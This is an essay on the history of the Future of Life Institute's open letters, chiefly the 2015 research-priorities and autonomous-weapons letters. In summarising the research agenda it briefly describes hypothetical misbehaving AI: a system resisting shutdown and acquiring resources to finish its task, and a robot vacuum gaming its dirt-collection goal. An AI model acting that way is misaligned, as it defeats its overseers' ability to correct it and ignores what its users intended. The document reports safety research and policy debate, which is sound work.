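# The Future of Life Institute's Open Letters, 2015 to 2017, and the 2023 Pause Letter

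## The Future of Life Institute and what an open letter does

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI). Five people founded it in the Boston area in 2014. It is best known for its open letters.

In January 2015 FLI published a letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" (the research-priorities letter). That July it published another, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control (the autonomous-weapons letter). In January 2017 it published 23 principles for AI (the Asilomar Principles), which grew out of an FLI conference at Asilomar, California. Thousands of people signed each of the three. In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then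 OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months (the pause letter).

The pause letter set off a worldwide argument within days. One possible explanation is that FLI had become good at open letters after eight years of practice. Another is lucky timing, since GPT-4 was two weeks old and newspapers might have reported almost any warning signed by famous people. Both could be partly true. Judging how much each mattered requires some knowledge of what FLI was when it began, how AI researchers then regarded its subject, and how open letters have an effect.

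### A volunteer group in Boston

FLI's founders were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychology researcher; Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist; Victoria Krakovna, then a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard; and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Tallinn already funded groups that studied existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and had co-founded one of them, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. According to CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), FLI's mission was to "catalyze and support research and initiatives for safeguarding life" and to develop optimistic visions of the future.

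In practice, FLI focused on outreach. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley did technical work on making advanced AI safe, and in 2014 it announced that it would leave public outreach to others. CSER and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute concentrated more on research. FLI's founders had volunteers and academic contacts at Harvard and MIT, and thought they were well placed to do outreach.

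They held their launch event on 24 May 2014 in an MIT auditorium. *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) lists as panelists the geneticists George Church and Ting Wu, Andrew McAfee of MIT on the economy, the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek, and Tallinn. The actor Alan Alda moderated. Wilczek's subject was near-term AI and autonomous weapons, fourteen months before FLI's letter on the same subject.

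Volunteers ran FLI at this stage, on seed money from Tallinn and a second donor, Matt Wage, but it had an impressive advisory board. Its members included Stephen Hawking, Church and Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading textbook on AI. Alda and Morgan Freeman, both of whom Tegmark already knew, were also on the board. When somebody asked online why Freeman was on a *scientific* advisory board, Krakovna replied that he was an experienced science communicator and could advise on outreach.

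FLI, which now reports more than 35 full-time staff, was slow to hire. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended $100,000 for FLI in 2016, and Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute General Support* puts the communications staff at two people, one of them a recent hire. The two letters of 2015 therefore came from an organisation with a very small payroll, although by that summer it was also running a research grant programme funded by $10 million from Elon Musk, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*.

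### Why AI risk had little scientific standing

Most leading AI experts did not share FLI's worries. The best record of their views comes from a panel that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft convened in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a major scientific society in the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Barbara Grosz. One group discussed shorter-term problems, another discussed ethics and law, and a group on long-term outcomes considered the "intelligence explosion", the idea that computers might one day design computers more intelligent than themselves.

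In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported overall scepticism about such an explosion and about any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. They attributed much of the public's fear to popular novels and films. The group even suggested that scientists tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and explain why researchers felt comfortable.

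Yet the same panel wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some members also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, to help judge how likely one was. A researcher could thus think talk of robot takeover rather silly and still favour work on reliable systems. FLI used its first letter to appeal to such researchers.

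The panel had met at Asilomar in February 2009, partly because molecular biologists had gathered there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA, then a new technique for splicing genetic material. Horvitz and Selman noted limits to the comparison. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own experiments and faced an urgent problem, whereas AI researchers openly called progress in their field somewhat disappointing.

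Bart Selman, the panel's co-chair, later described the mood in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides that FLI put on its website. He recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years on, he saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, chiefly because machines had finally begun to see and hear, but no consensus on what to do. He thought the field could perhaps agree on a ban on autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying techniques would be much harder. Horvitz, meanwhile, had given the field a long-running study of its own, which *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces to the AAAI panel.

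The most prominent warnings of 2014 still came mostly from outside FLI. In early May, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek wrote *Stephen Hawking*, an article in the Independent that used the film *Transcendence* as its starting point. They argued that no physical law prevents particles from computing better than a human brain does, and that machines with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design. They wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on whether anyone can control it at all. They complained that little serious research on the question was happening outside four non-profit institutes, including FLI, which had not yet held its launch.

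Three of these authors were physicists, and only Russell worked on AI. They were also recommending organisations to which some of them had ties. Tegmark had co-founded FLI, and he, Hawking and Russell all sat on CSER's advisory board, as the University of Cambridge (2014) noted when it publicised the article. The newspaper's biographical notes listed their university posts and prizes but not these ties.

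In October 2014 Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at MIT that building AI was like summoning a demon. In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Both warnings made headlines, and both fitted Selman's description of an alarm from outside the field. FLI needed to show that AI researchers themselves, not just famous outsiders, took the subject seriously, and a list of their signatures was an easy way to do so.

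### The parts of an open letter

*Open Letters in Closed Societies* (De Baets, 2024), a study of letters by historians, defines the open letter as an unauthorised public statement to political leaders or fellow historians, with the general public as a silent reader. The definition also fits scientists' letters reasonably well. Someone who only wanted to reach the addressee could write privately, so much of the effect has to come from the silent readers.

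The text of an open letter is short because each added sentence gives potential signatories something else to object to. Vague wording also helps attract signatories. In a sceptical blog post, *Open letter*, Heskes says the popularity of such letters is remarkably easy to manipulate, since more cautious phrasing attracts more signatories. If he is right, a long list partly reflects how little the text commits anyone to, and comparing two letters by their number of signatories can be badly misleading.

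The organisers put well-known signatories at the top of the list. Readers who cannot judge the claim can at least see who supports it, but standing in one field is weak evidence of judgement in another. John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, objected similarly to scientists' petitions during the COVID-19 pandemic, when experts signed rival letters on lockdowns. According to Times Higher Education's *Are open letters an appropriate channel for scientific debate?*, he thought that signatories might lack expertise in key parts of the question and that the petitions created a false sense of certainty.

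The total number of signatures suggests that the worry extends beyond a few eccentrics. The total keeps growing after the letter is released, so a count means little without the date it was taken.

Organisers also time a letter for when reporters have another reason to write about the subject, such as a conference or a new product, because coverage is a large part of what they want. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), FLI's announcement of the research-priorities letter, states the letter's argument in one sentence and then lists thirteen outlets that covered the letter.

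Finally, letters differ in how much they demand of people. In *Contentious Performances*, a study of protest in Britain, Charles Tilly calls a claim contentious when it bears on someone else's interests. By that standard FLI's first letter was barely contentious, since more research on reliable AI threatens almost nobody. A pause in training would have delayed the leading laboratories and cost them money. One would expect such a demand to attract more opposition, however skilful its organisers were.

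Tilly also held that social movements make public displays of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, a list that Doherty and Hayes (2018) discuss at length in *Tactics and Strategic Action*. An open letter displays worthiness and numbers well, and gives at least an appearance of unity. It does poorly on commitment, because signing takes a minute and signatories don't have to do anything afterwards.

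TheRussell-Einstein Manifesto, a warning about nuclear war, is the precedent closest to FLI's purposes. Bertrand Russell released it at a London press conference on 9 July 1955, and its eleven signatories included Russell and Albert Einstein. *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) asked scientists to meet at a conference. They did so in 1957 at Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and a lasting international organisation grew out of the meeting, according to Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto*.

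### What it means to have a repertoire

People choose this form over others, Tilly argues, because in a given time and place they learn a limited number of ways to make claims and mostly stick with them. One of his examples is a single day in London in May 1768, when boatmen and dock workers took a complaint to the Lord Mayor, a crowd carried a gallows with a boot hanging from it (a pun on the name of Lord Bute, the king's adviser), and hatters refused to work until their wages rose. By 1834, opponents of the tariff on imported grain were advertising an indoor meeting with a chairman, speeches and a vote on a petition to Parliament. Londoners in each period immediately recognized the forms then in use.

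A repertoire, in this sense, is the set of practised forms of public action that a group can reuse. The political scientist Sidney Tarrow, whom Doherty and Hayes quote, says it includes what people do in a conflict, what they know how to do, and what others expect them to do.

To have a repertoire, then, an organisation needs skills and contacts that last beyond each letter. Its staff must know how to draft a text that people who disagree about much else will sign, how to check the signatures, and how to deal with the press. They must also be able to reach past signatories who might sign again. Some of this comes from producing the letters. *Conflating scholarly and science communication practices*, a study of nine open letters on climate change with interviews of thirteen initiators and co-authors, connects producing such letters with peer review and building a professional community. Earlier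 letters also shape what people expect of later ones. A journalist who has reported on one FLI letter knows what the next one is, and a scientist who regretted signing one may hesitate to sign another.

There is some evidence that FLI had these things. Future of Life Institute's *Our history* lists a mobilisation of scientists behind the nuclear ban treaty in 2017, a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons in 2018, and a letter to the European Commission on AI regulation in 2020, so FLI kept up the practice between the Asilomar Principles and the pause letter. The institute's *Our people* still listed all five founders as board members in 2024. Open Philanthropy had already praised FLI's network and ability to execute in 2016, and credited it with bringing attention and credibility to AI risk.

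Open Philanthropy had already put more than a million dollars into FLI's grant programme when it published that praise, and FLI's staff reviewed the page before publication, so its doubts are perhaps more credible. It was unsure that FLI could have the same effect outside AI, and thought FLI's public writing up to then was unlikely to improve press coverage. By this account, FLI's strength in 2016 was the people it could bring together, and there was much less sign that it was good at publicity.

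It is difficult to speak of FLI's repertoire because, as Doherty and Hayes stress, a repertoire in Tilly's sense does not belong to any one set of actors. Once a tactic is familiar, anyone can use it, including opponents. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) accordingly treats mass open letters as a key tactic of the wider community that opposed autonomous weapons. If anyone could use the form, a newcomer with strong signatories and good timing might have done as well in 2023 as FLI did. The case that FLI's earlier letters helped the 2023 letter therefore has to rest on what FLI itself carried over: people it could call on, methods it had tried, and a name that reporters and scientists recognised.

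The four texts differ in how much they asked for and whom they asked. The dates below are release dates, which differ from the dates on FLI's letter pages for the texts of 2015 to 2017.

| Text | Release | Occasion | Addressee | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-priorities letter | 11 January 2015 | FLI's conference in Puerto Rico, 2–5 January | AI researchers, and by implication their funders | More research on making AI robust and beneficial |
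| Autonomous-weapons letter | 28 July 2015 | An international AI conference in Buenos Aires | Governments, by implication | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control |
| Asilomar Principles | January 2017 | FLI's conference at Asilomar earlier that month | AI researchers, developers and policymakers | Support for 23 principles, with no single action or deadline |
| Pause letter | Late March 2023 | The release of GPT-4 two weeks before | AI laboratories, and governments if the laboratories would not act | A halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |

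## The January 2015 letter on AI research priorities

FLI's first open letter grew out of a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Roughly 70 researchers attended, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). FLI had planned the meeting for at least six months, so planning must have started within weeks of FLI's launch event. FLI did not tell the press beforehand and let no reporters in. It applied a strict form of the Chatham House Rule, under which nobody could share another participant's talk or remarks without permission.

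The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) names the eleven members of the scientific organising committee. Tegmark was the only FLI founder among them. The others included Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel, and the three founders of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. Tallinn, FLI and CSER supplied the money and organisational support. FLI was less than a year old, but senior AI researchers had helped plan the meeting to which it was inviting others in their field.

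The programme covered law, the economy and the prospects for human-level AI. The speakers at a three-hour session on Sunday 4 January, titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", were Musk, Tallinn, Selman and Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how machines far more intelligent than people might defeat humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sat on the panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind. Participants therefore had plenty of time to discuss the most alarming scenarios in private, but the letter leaves them out.

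### From research agenda to letter

The letter is a cover note to a research agenda that was written first and has the same title. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) describe the agenda as the basis for the letter and credit the conference's attendees with input. Daniel Dewey worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Two FLI members, János Kramár and Richard Mallah, contributed heavily to the first draft, and the many people who sent comments include Hassabis of DeepMind and MIRI's director.

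One participant wrote on a Future of Humanity Institute page (2015) that the letter circulated at the conference, which explains how FLI could release it with signatures. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, reports over 70 signatories, and a week later there were more than 4,000.

Some of the letter's most valuable signatures came from outside the conference. Yann LeCun ran Facebook's AI laboratory, Geoffrey Hinton divided his time between Toronto and Google, and Yoshua Bengio taught in Montreal. All three were leaders in deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks and was then transforming speech and image recognition. Oren Etzioni headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. None of the four is listed in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), the conference's list of participants, but all four are among the first fifteen names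 in the list of earliest signatories that AI Magazine later printed. Somebody must have approached them separately, so the institute could already reach people beyond those it had flown to Puerto Rico.

### A calm text

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) still carries the letter's four paragraphs in full. The first is a short history of AI research, including "remarkable successes" in speech recognition, machine translation and other tasks. In the second, the signatories say they expect progress to continue because once a technique makes money, even a small improvement is worth a lot of money, which attracts more investment. They call the potential benefits "huge" and consider the end of disease and poverty "not unfathomable". They conclude that it is therefore important to research how to gain these benefits "while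 avoiding potential pitfalls".

The word "pitfalls" appears only once, and the signatories give no examples. "Benefit" and "beneficial" together appear six times. The words "risk", "danger", "safety", "superintelligence" and "extinction" do not appear.

In the third paragraph, the signatories recommend expanded research to make increasingly capable AI systems robust and beneficial, adding that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They name the AAAI panel as a precedent. They do not ask anyone to stop or slow down, and they propose no law, sum of money or deadline. Their boldest claim is that AI research has so far concentrated on techniques that are neutral about purpose, and that work on AI's benefit to society would significantly expand the field.

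Members of FLI's circle had written about AI in more alarming terms eight months earlier, when Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek asked in the Independent whether anyone would be able to control it in the long run. All four signed this letter, so its milder wording was almost certainly a deliberate choice, made for readers who disliked alarming talk.

### What the research document proposed

The accompanying document is much more specific than the letter. The January version was 12 pages long, and AI Magazine printed a version at the end of the year. Russell and colleagues divide the research priorities into short-term and long-term ones.

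The short-term part of the document begins with open research questions in economics, law and ethics. One is which jobs machines will take over, and in what order. Another is who is liable when a self-driving car kills someone, even if such cars save many lives overall. The questions about autonomous weapons are whether they can comply with the laws of war and, if states were to ban them, how to define autonomy precisely enough.

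For computer science it sets out four problems:

- Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties. ("Did I build the system right?")
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements doesn't also behave in unwanted ways. ("Did I build the right system?")
- Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping meaningful human control once the system is running. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

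The difference between verification and validity matters most for the rest of the argument. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even when the proof is correct, φ may be false in the real world, or ψ may not capture what people wanted. Russell and colleagues illustrate the second failure with a robot vacuum cleaner. If its goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible and it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. The designer should have specified a clean floor. No proof can catch this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the specification against.

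The long-term part concerns systems that might learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues do not predict when or whether such systems will arrive, claiming only that few researchers would confidently call the probability negligible. They note that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. They argue that a non-negligible probability is enough to justify a modest investment, just as a household buys fire insurance without expecting a fire.

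The same four problems return in harder forms. Verification is harder because a system might rewrite itself many times, and ideally it would prove each new version safe before switching to it. Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes this difficult, since a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot straightforwardly prove the reliability of another system that reasons the same way. Validity is harder because people could not write down everything they value, just as a programmer could not turn all of the law into a formula. One alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from how they behave. Security might require containers that isolate an untrusted system from the world.

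The document's discussion of control comes closest to the fears in Bostrom's book. A system that picks whichever actions best complete its task may act to avoid being switched off, because it can't finish the task afterwards, and may acquire resources for a similar reason. Russell and colleagues recommend work on "corrigible" systems, which let people shut them down or repurpose them. They also include research on an intelligence explosion, though they quote the AAAI panel's overall scepticism on the same page.

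Both parts use the same four headings, so an engineer who verified control software for cars and a MIRI theorist who worried about self-improving machines could each find their work under "verification". The document presents the long-term problems as harder versions of ordinary ones, which was probably its most useful feature for FLI.

### Why people who disagreed could sign

The signatories disagreed sharply about what AI was likely to become. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had spent years warning about superintelligence. Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founders wanted to build general AI, and Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, was doing deep-learning research at Google. Two months after the letter, LeCun told Popular Science, in *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, that human-level AI was a difficult and perhaps hopeless goal, so superintelligence was moot for the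 foreseeable future. Dileep George, who had spoken in Puerto Rico and also signed the letter, hoped to imitate human intelligence at his company, Vicarious, but thought the field was a long way from building anything that should concern the public.

None of the signatories had to give up their views. Someone who expects superintelligence within decades and someone who thinks it may never come can both want machines that do what their users intend. The insurance argument also meant that they didn't have to agree on when superintelligence might arrive.

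Some people signed for opposite reasons. Selman told Popular Science that the letter was meant to calm hysteria in the press and draw attention to near-term problems, such as a mortgage company's software that digs too far into an applicant's data and breaks privacy law without anyone intending it. He said of an AI takeover that "it's not that big of a worry for us." He thought that "a few people" might study runaway AI as a pure research question, much as physicists might calculate the effects of a cosmic disaster. Someone in Yudkowsky's position could sign in the hope that many more people would study it.

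The request also suited researchers, who were recommending more work of a kind that they or their students might do. It would not harm anyone's existing projects, and companies that signed gave up nothing either.

For these reasons, a signature on the letter, even Hinton's or LeCun's, does not show that the signer feared superintelligence in 2015. The letter's request was not very new either, since the AAAI panel had recommended research on understanding and verifying complex systems in 2009. But the heads of the main industrial laboratories and the presidents of two major AI societies publicly put their names to a programme that treated loss of control as a legitimate research topic, which hardly anyone in the field had done before.

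### Headlines about danger

Many newspapers and websites presented the letter differently. Littman (2015), a computer scientist at Brown University, cited two headlines, one about an "ominous warning" from leading scientists and the other about AI experts promising to keep people safe from machines. Popular Science, which considered the letter "a pretty bloodless affair", singled out CNET and BBC News for presenting it as a call to protect people from machines and to rein in AI research. Neither outlet had quoted anyone who helped write the letter, and both had used earlier remarks by Musk and Hawking instead.

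Some coverage was more careful. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* went through the research document and quoted its questions on liability, weapons and verification. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* (2015) praised the article as one of "unfortunately few serious reviews", though the line under CIO's headline still referred to AI "developing beyond human control".

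FLI has some responsibility for this. The headlines misdescribed the text, but the reporters knew that FLI had published it, and FLI's stated purpose was to reduce existential risk. FLI had also put Musk and Hawking among the named signatories, weeks after both had publicly warned about AI in very strong terms, so an editor in a hurry had quotations ready from two of the most famous people on the list. FLI doesn't seem to have minded the exposure much. When Galef announced the letter on FLI's website, he listed the BBC and CNET under "sample media coverage", next to the Popular Science article that attacked them.

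Littman criticized both the press and FLI. Many of his colleagues had signed, he wrote, to support avoiding potential pitfalls, but reporters took the sentence about systems doing "what we want them to do" as an admission that researchers might be creating something uncontrollable. He also thought the letter implied that AI researchers were "asleep at the wheel", which he called untrue. He considered an intelligence explosion science fiction. He argued that faster computers have to be manufactured, at steeply rising cost, and that most of the problems associated with human intelligence belong to a class that computer scientists believe no fast program can solve exactly.

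The first of these points is a reasonable objection to a very sudden explosion. The second is weaker than Littman suggests. He concedes that people get around such problems with rough mental models, and he doesn't explain why a machine couldn't do the same, and do it better. He had few objections to the request itself. He listed other, near-term dangers, including trading programs that crash the economy and power grids that shut down after a fluctuation, and ended by welcoming a discussion of how to make AI "robust and beneficial", a phrase from the letter.

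Other researchers blamed the celebrities. Bengio, who had signed, told Popular Science that people in his field worried about fear-mongering. He said it could drive away students and investors, and that an unstable person who believed the claims might attack researchers. In April a researcher complained in TechCrunch's *Stop Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak was "poisoning the well", along with Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates. Wozniak, Musk and Hawking had all signed the letter, and their names brought it public attention but irritated the researchers whose support it most needed.

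### The organisers' reply and Musk's money

The coverage alarmed Krakovna. She told Popular Science that FLI had wanted to show AI researchers as "a community of responsible people" who were trying to build beneficial machines. Russell and colleagues added a defence to the research document. They wrote that others had called their agenda "anti-AI" and that they "vigorously contest" the description, because researchers have a duty to make sure AI's effects are good.

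The calmer message soon competed with a more alarming one from Musk. On 15 January, four days after the letter's release, he announced he would give FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. In a video, he spoke of scenarios in which human civilisation does not recover. Popular Science updated its defence of the letter to admit that it had underplayed FLI's interest in acting on superintelligence, or perhaps underestimated how panicked Musk was. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) shows how some editors presented the gift.

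FLI's allies also gave different replies. Unlike Selman, Russell did not play down superintelligence. In *The real threat computers pose is artificial stupidity, not intelligence* (2015), a New York Times article reprinted by TimesLIVE, he said people wrongly assume that a machine is a threat only if it is conscious. He cited a well-known thought experiment about a program that pursues the production of paper clips at everyone's expense. The program does harm without malice or awareness because it lacks "a background value structure", the unstated sense of what else matters that a human employee would bring to the job. This is the vacuum cleaner's problem on a far larger scale, and a much more serious worry than Selman's mortgage software.

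### Thirty-seven grants

The gift funded the kind of research the letter had called for. Most of the money was for AI researchers, and the rest was for work in economics, law, ethics and policy, and for meetings and outreach. FLI opened applications to anyone on 22 January and by the end of March had received about 300, for a total of about $100 million (Future of Life Institute, *AI grant results*, 2015). Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter of applicants to send full proposals by 17 May.

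In early July, FLI announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million over up to three years. Musk's donation covered $6 million of this. The other $1,186,000 came from the Open Philanthropy Project, which at the time shared staff with the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that Open Philanthropy's staff had followed the applications closely and concluded that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, helped them review the first round.

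The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes each project, and the topics closely follow the research document. Three projects were about learning people's preferences from their behaviour. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University planned systems that explain their decisions to people, and Thomas Dietterich, AAAI's president, planned systems that detect situations unlike any they have encountered. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI proposed to study how to keep a superintelligent system's interests aligned with human values. Heather Roff, who had spoken on autonomous weapons in Puerto Rico, received money to study "meaningful human control" over them.

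By far the largest award, $1.5 million or about a fifth of the money, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge policy research centre that Bostrom was to lead. Bostrom had written *Superintelligence*, but the letter never uses that word. Most of the remaining money went to more conventional academic work. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reports a much smaller grant of $49,310, which would help to pay one part-time researcher.

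Several grant winners had helped bring about the letter. Russell and Francesca Rossi, who both received grants, sat on FLI's scientific advisory board and the conference's organising committee. Dewey, a co-author of the research document, helped administer the competition. Such overlaps are common in a small field, and GiveWell thought the review panel had judged consistently on quality and had not unduly favoured mainstream academics or established AI safety researchers. But GiveWell was not a complete outsider, as it disclosed many friendships and former jobs that linked its own staff to applicants and administrators.

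GiveWell found significantly fewer very strong first-round proposals than FLI had led it to expect. It also noted that some applicants weren't sure which kinds of research were eligible, that reviewers' advice to keep budgets under $100,000 was poorly explained, and that some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. GiveWell suspected that this was one reason deep learning was under-represented among the winners. In hindsight that was a serious gap, since the pause letter concerned systems built with deep learning.

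### What the letter achieved

FLI claims that the letter led to Musk's donation. In its July announcement, it wrote that seeing such widespread agreement "moved" Musk to fund the programme, and it quoted him: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." The same quotation appears in FLI's original announcement of the gift, which *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reproduced.

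There are reasons to doubt that the letter was decisive. Musk had been warning about AI since the previous year and already advised CSER. He had also spoken at the Puerto Rico conference, which CSER (2015) connects with his gift. Four days is a short time to be persuaded and then arrange a $10 million programme. More likely, the conference and the letter together gave him a recipient and a respectable public reason for the gift. He might well have given money without the letter, but he would have found it harder to present the gift as support for something AI researchers wanted.

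The effect on research is better documented. GiveWell considered FLI's competition the field's first formal call for proposals and its first set of grants explicitly intended to fund mainstream academic work. FLI published a version of the research document alongside the call, so the text that signatories had endorsed in January became a guide to what the grants would fund. MIRI and the Oxford institute had already worked on these problems for years, and FLI brought in academics who could have worked on other things.

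GiveWell said the main risk was that the funded projects might contribute nothing useful, and it did not expect to be able to judge their success with confidence. It also thought it fairly likely that some of them would have found money elsewhere.

AI Magazine, which AAAI publishes, also printed the letter in its Winter 2015 issue, among the letters to the editor, as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and ran the research document as an article. AAAI was hardly neutral, since its president had been the second person to sign. Still, the society's magazine was now carrying several pages on how to keep control of very capable machines, six years after an AAAI panel had suggested reassuring the public about the radical scenarios.

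FLI also formed working relationships that year. Galef's (2015) *January 2015 Newsletter* announced that Rossi, then president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), had joined FLI's advisory board that month. The 37 teams had to report their progress to FLI every year, which kept it in touch with academics long after they had signed. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, welcomed the research document's questions about them. Its spokesman was due to debate the subject at AAAI's annual conference on 29 January, with Dietterich as moderator.

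## The July 2015 letter against autonomous weapons

In July 2015 many of the people who had signed the research-priorities letter signed a second one, asking governments to ban a class of weapons. Reporters often attributed it to FLI alone, although FLI had done only part of the work.

### Who did what

The letter was Russell's idea, according to a National Public Radio report carried by GBH (2015), and he helped to draft it. His main partner was Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. Their press release, which Robohub published as *World's leading AI and Robotics researchers join forces to call for ban* (2015), came from Sydney and referred journalists to Walsh and a communications specialist at his research organisation, not to FLI. Russell and Walsh announced the letter on 28 July in Buenos Aires, at the opening of the IJCAI conference. Russell was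 due to speak there the next day on "Killer robots, the end of humanity, and all that".

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) lists FLI's tasks as hosting the letter, verifying signatures and managing the list of signatories, and names Tegmark as the contact for administrative questions. In *Open letter on AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) wrote that FLI had "helped organize" the letter. GBH called FLI the organiser, which gave the institute more public credit than it had claimed.

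More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers and nearly 1,000 other people had signed the letter when it was announced. Hinton, Hassabis, Etzioni, Musk, Hawking and Wozniak all signed again. At least five members of the sceptical AAAI panel also signed, including its chairs, Horvitz and Selman. Selman had guessed that the field might agree on a ban on autonomous lethal drones and, judging by the signatures, he was right.

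The organisers listed the researchers separately from "other endorsers", a group that included Musk, Hawking, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. This made it harder to mistake a celebrity for a representative of the field, but much of the press coverage still focused on the celebrities.

By July 2015, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was two years old and had 54 member organisations in 25 countries. It wanted a treaty under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the forum in which states discuss autonomous weapons. States had already held two expert meetings there, and Russell and Roff had addressed the second, in April 2015. The Campaign's *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) welcomed the letter and noted that states would decide by consensus on 13 November whether to continue their talks.

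### From cheap weapons to a ban

The letter defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". Its example is an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. It excludes cruise missiles, and also remotely piloted drones if humans make all the targeting decisions.

The letter first argued that AI had advanced so far that states could deploy autonomous weapons "within years, not decades", whether or not the law allowed it. Russell told GBH about an example already in service, a sentry robot in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. He said it could track a person from two miles away and shoot them very accurately. The robot had two modes, only one of which required a human's approval to fire.

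The signatories argue that if any major military power pushes ahead with autonomous weapons, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no costly or rare materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Sooner or later some would reach the black market, and from there terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories consider the weapons ideal for assassinations, for subduing a population and for killing members of one ethnic group.

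The signatories also say that most AI researchers have no interest in building weapons and don't want others to "tarnish their field" by doing so, because a public backlash could deprive society of the benefits of AI. They compare themselves to the chemists and biologists who supported the bans on chemical and biological weapons, and to the physicists who supported treaties against blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space. They call for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" to prevent an arms race.

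The Campaign usually made a broader case. In Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, one of its members doubted that algorithms could distinguish civilians from combatants or judge whether an attack was proportionate, as international law requires. The essay argued that nobody could be held responsible for the deaths if nobody knew in advance whom a weapon would attack. It also warned that hackers could turn the weapons on their owners and that machines could escalate a conflict without any human decision, and it asked whether people should ever leave a decision about life and death to a machine.

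The letter was easier to sign because it left out the question of whether machines could ever obey the laws of war, on which researchers disagreed. The omission also made its argument more durable. Doubts about whether machines can recognise civilians weaken as machines improve, but the worry about terrorists and warlords grows, because a weapon that reliably recognises its targets is more useful to somebody who wants to murder a particular group.

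The letter's argument is weakest where it moves from the danger of autonomous weapons to a ban. The weapons are likely to spread because they are cheap and need no special materials, but this also makes a ban hard to enforce. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, but they would have much more trouble checking for a quadcopter and some software.

### Which weapons the ban would cover

The letter defines neither "offensive" nor "meaningful human control". In January, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", which Russell co-wrote, had listed how to define autonomy precisely enough for a ban as an open research question. The question was still open when Russell signed the July letter calling for a ban.

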